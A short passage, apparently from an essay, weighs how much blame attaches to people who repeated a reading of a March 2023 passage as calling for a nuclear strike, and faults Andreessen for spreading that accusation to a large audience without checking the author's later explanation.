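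That user had a reasonable view of how the blame changes with time. A person who saw a nuclear strike in the passage on 30 March 2023 was reading an ambiguous sentence, amid anger on Twitter, before its author had explained it. By June, someone who wrote the same thing could have found the explanation in a minute. Not every later repetition was a lie, because people rarely check what they are already sure of, and the correction reached far fewer of them than the essay did. But a writer who publishes an accusation this serious ought to check it, and Andreessen was addressing a very large audience, unlike someone arguing in a comment thread.
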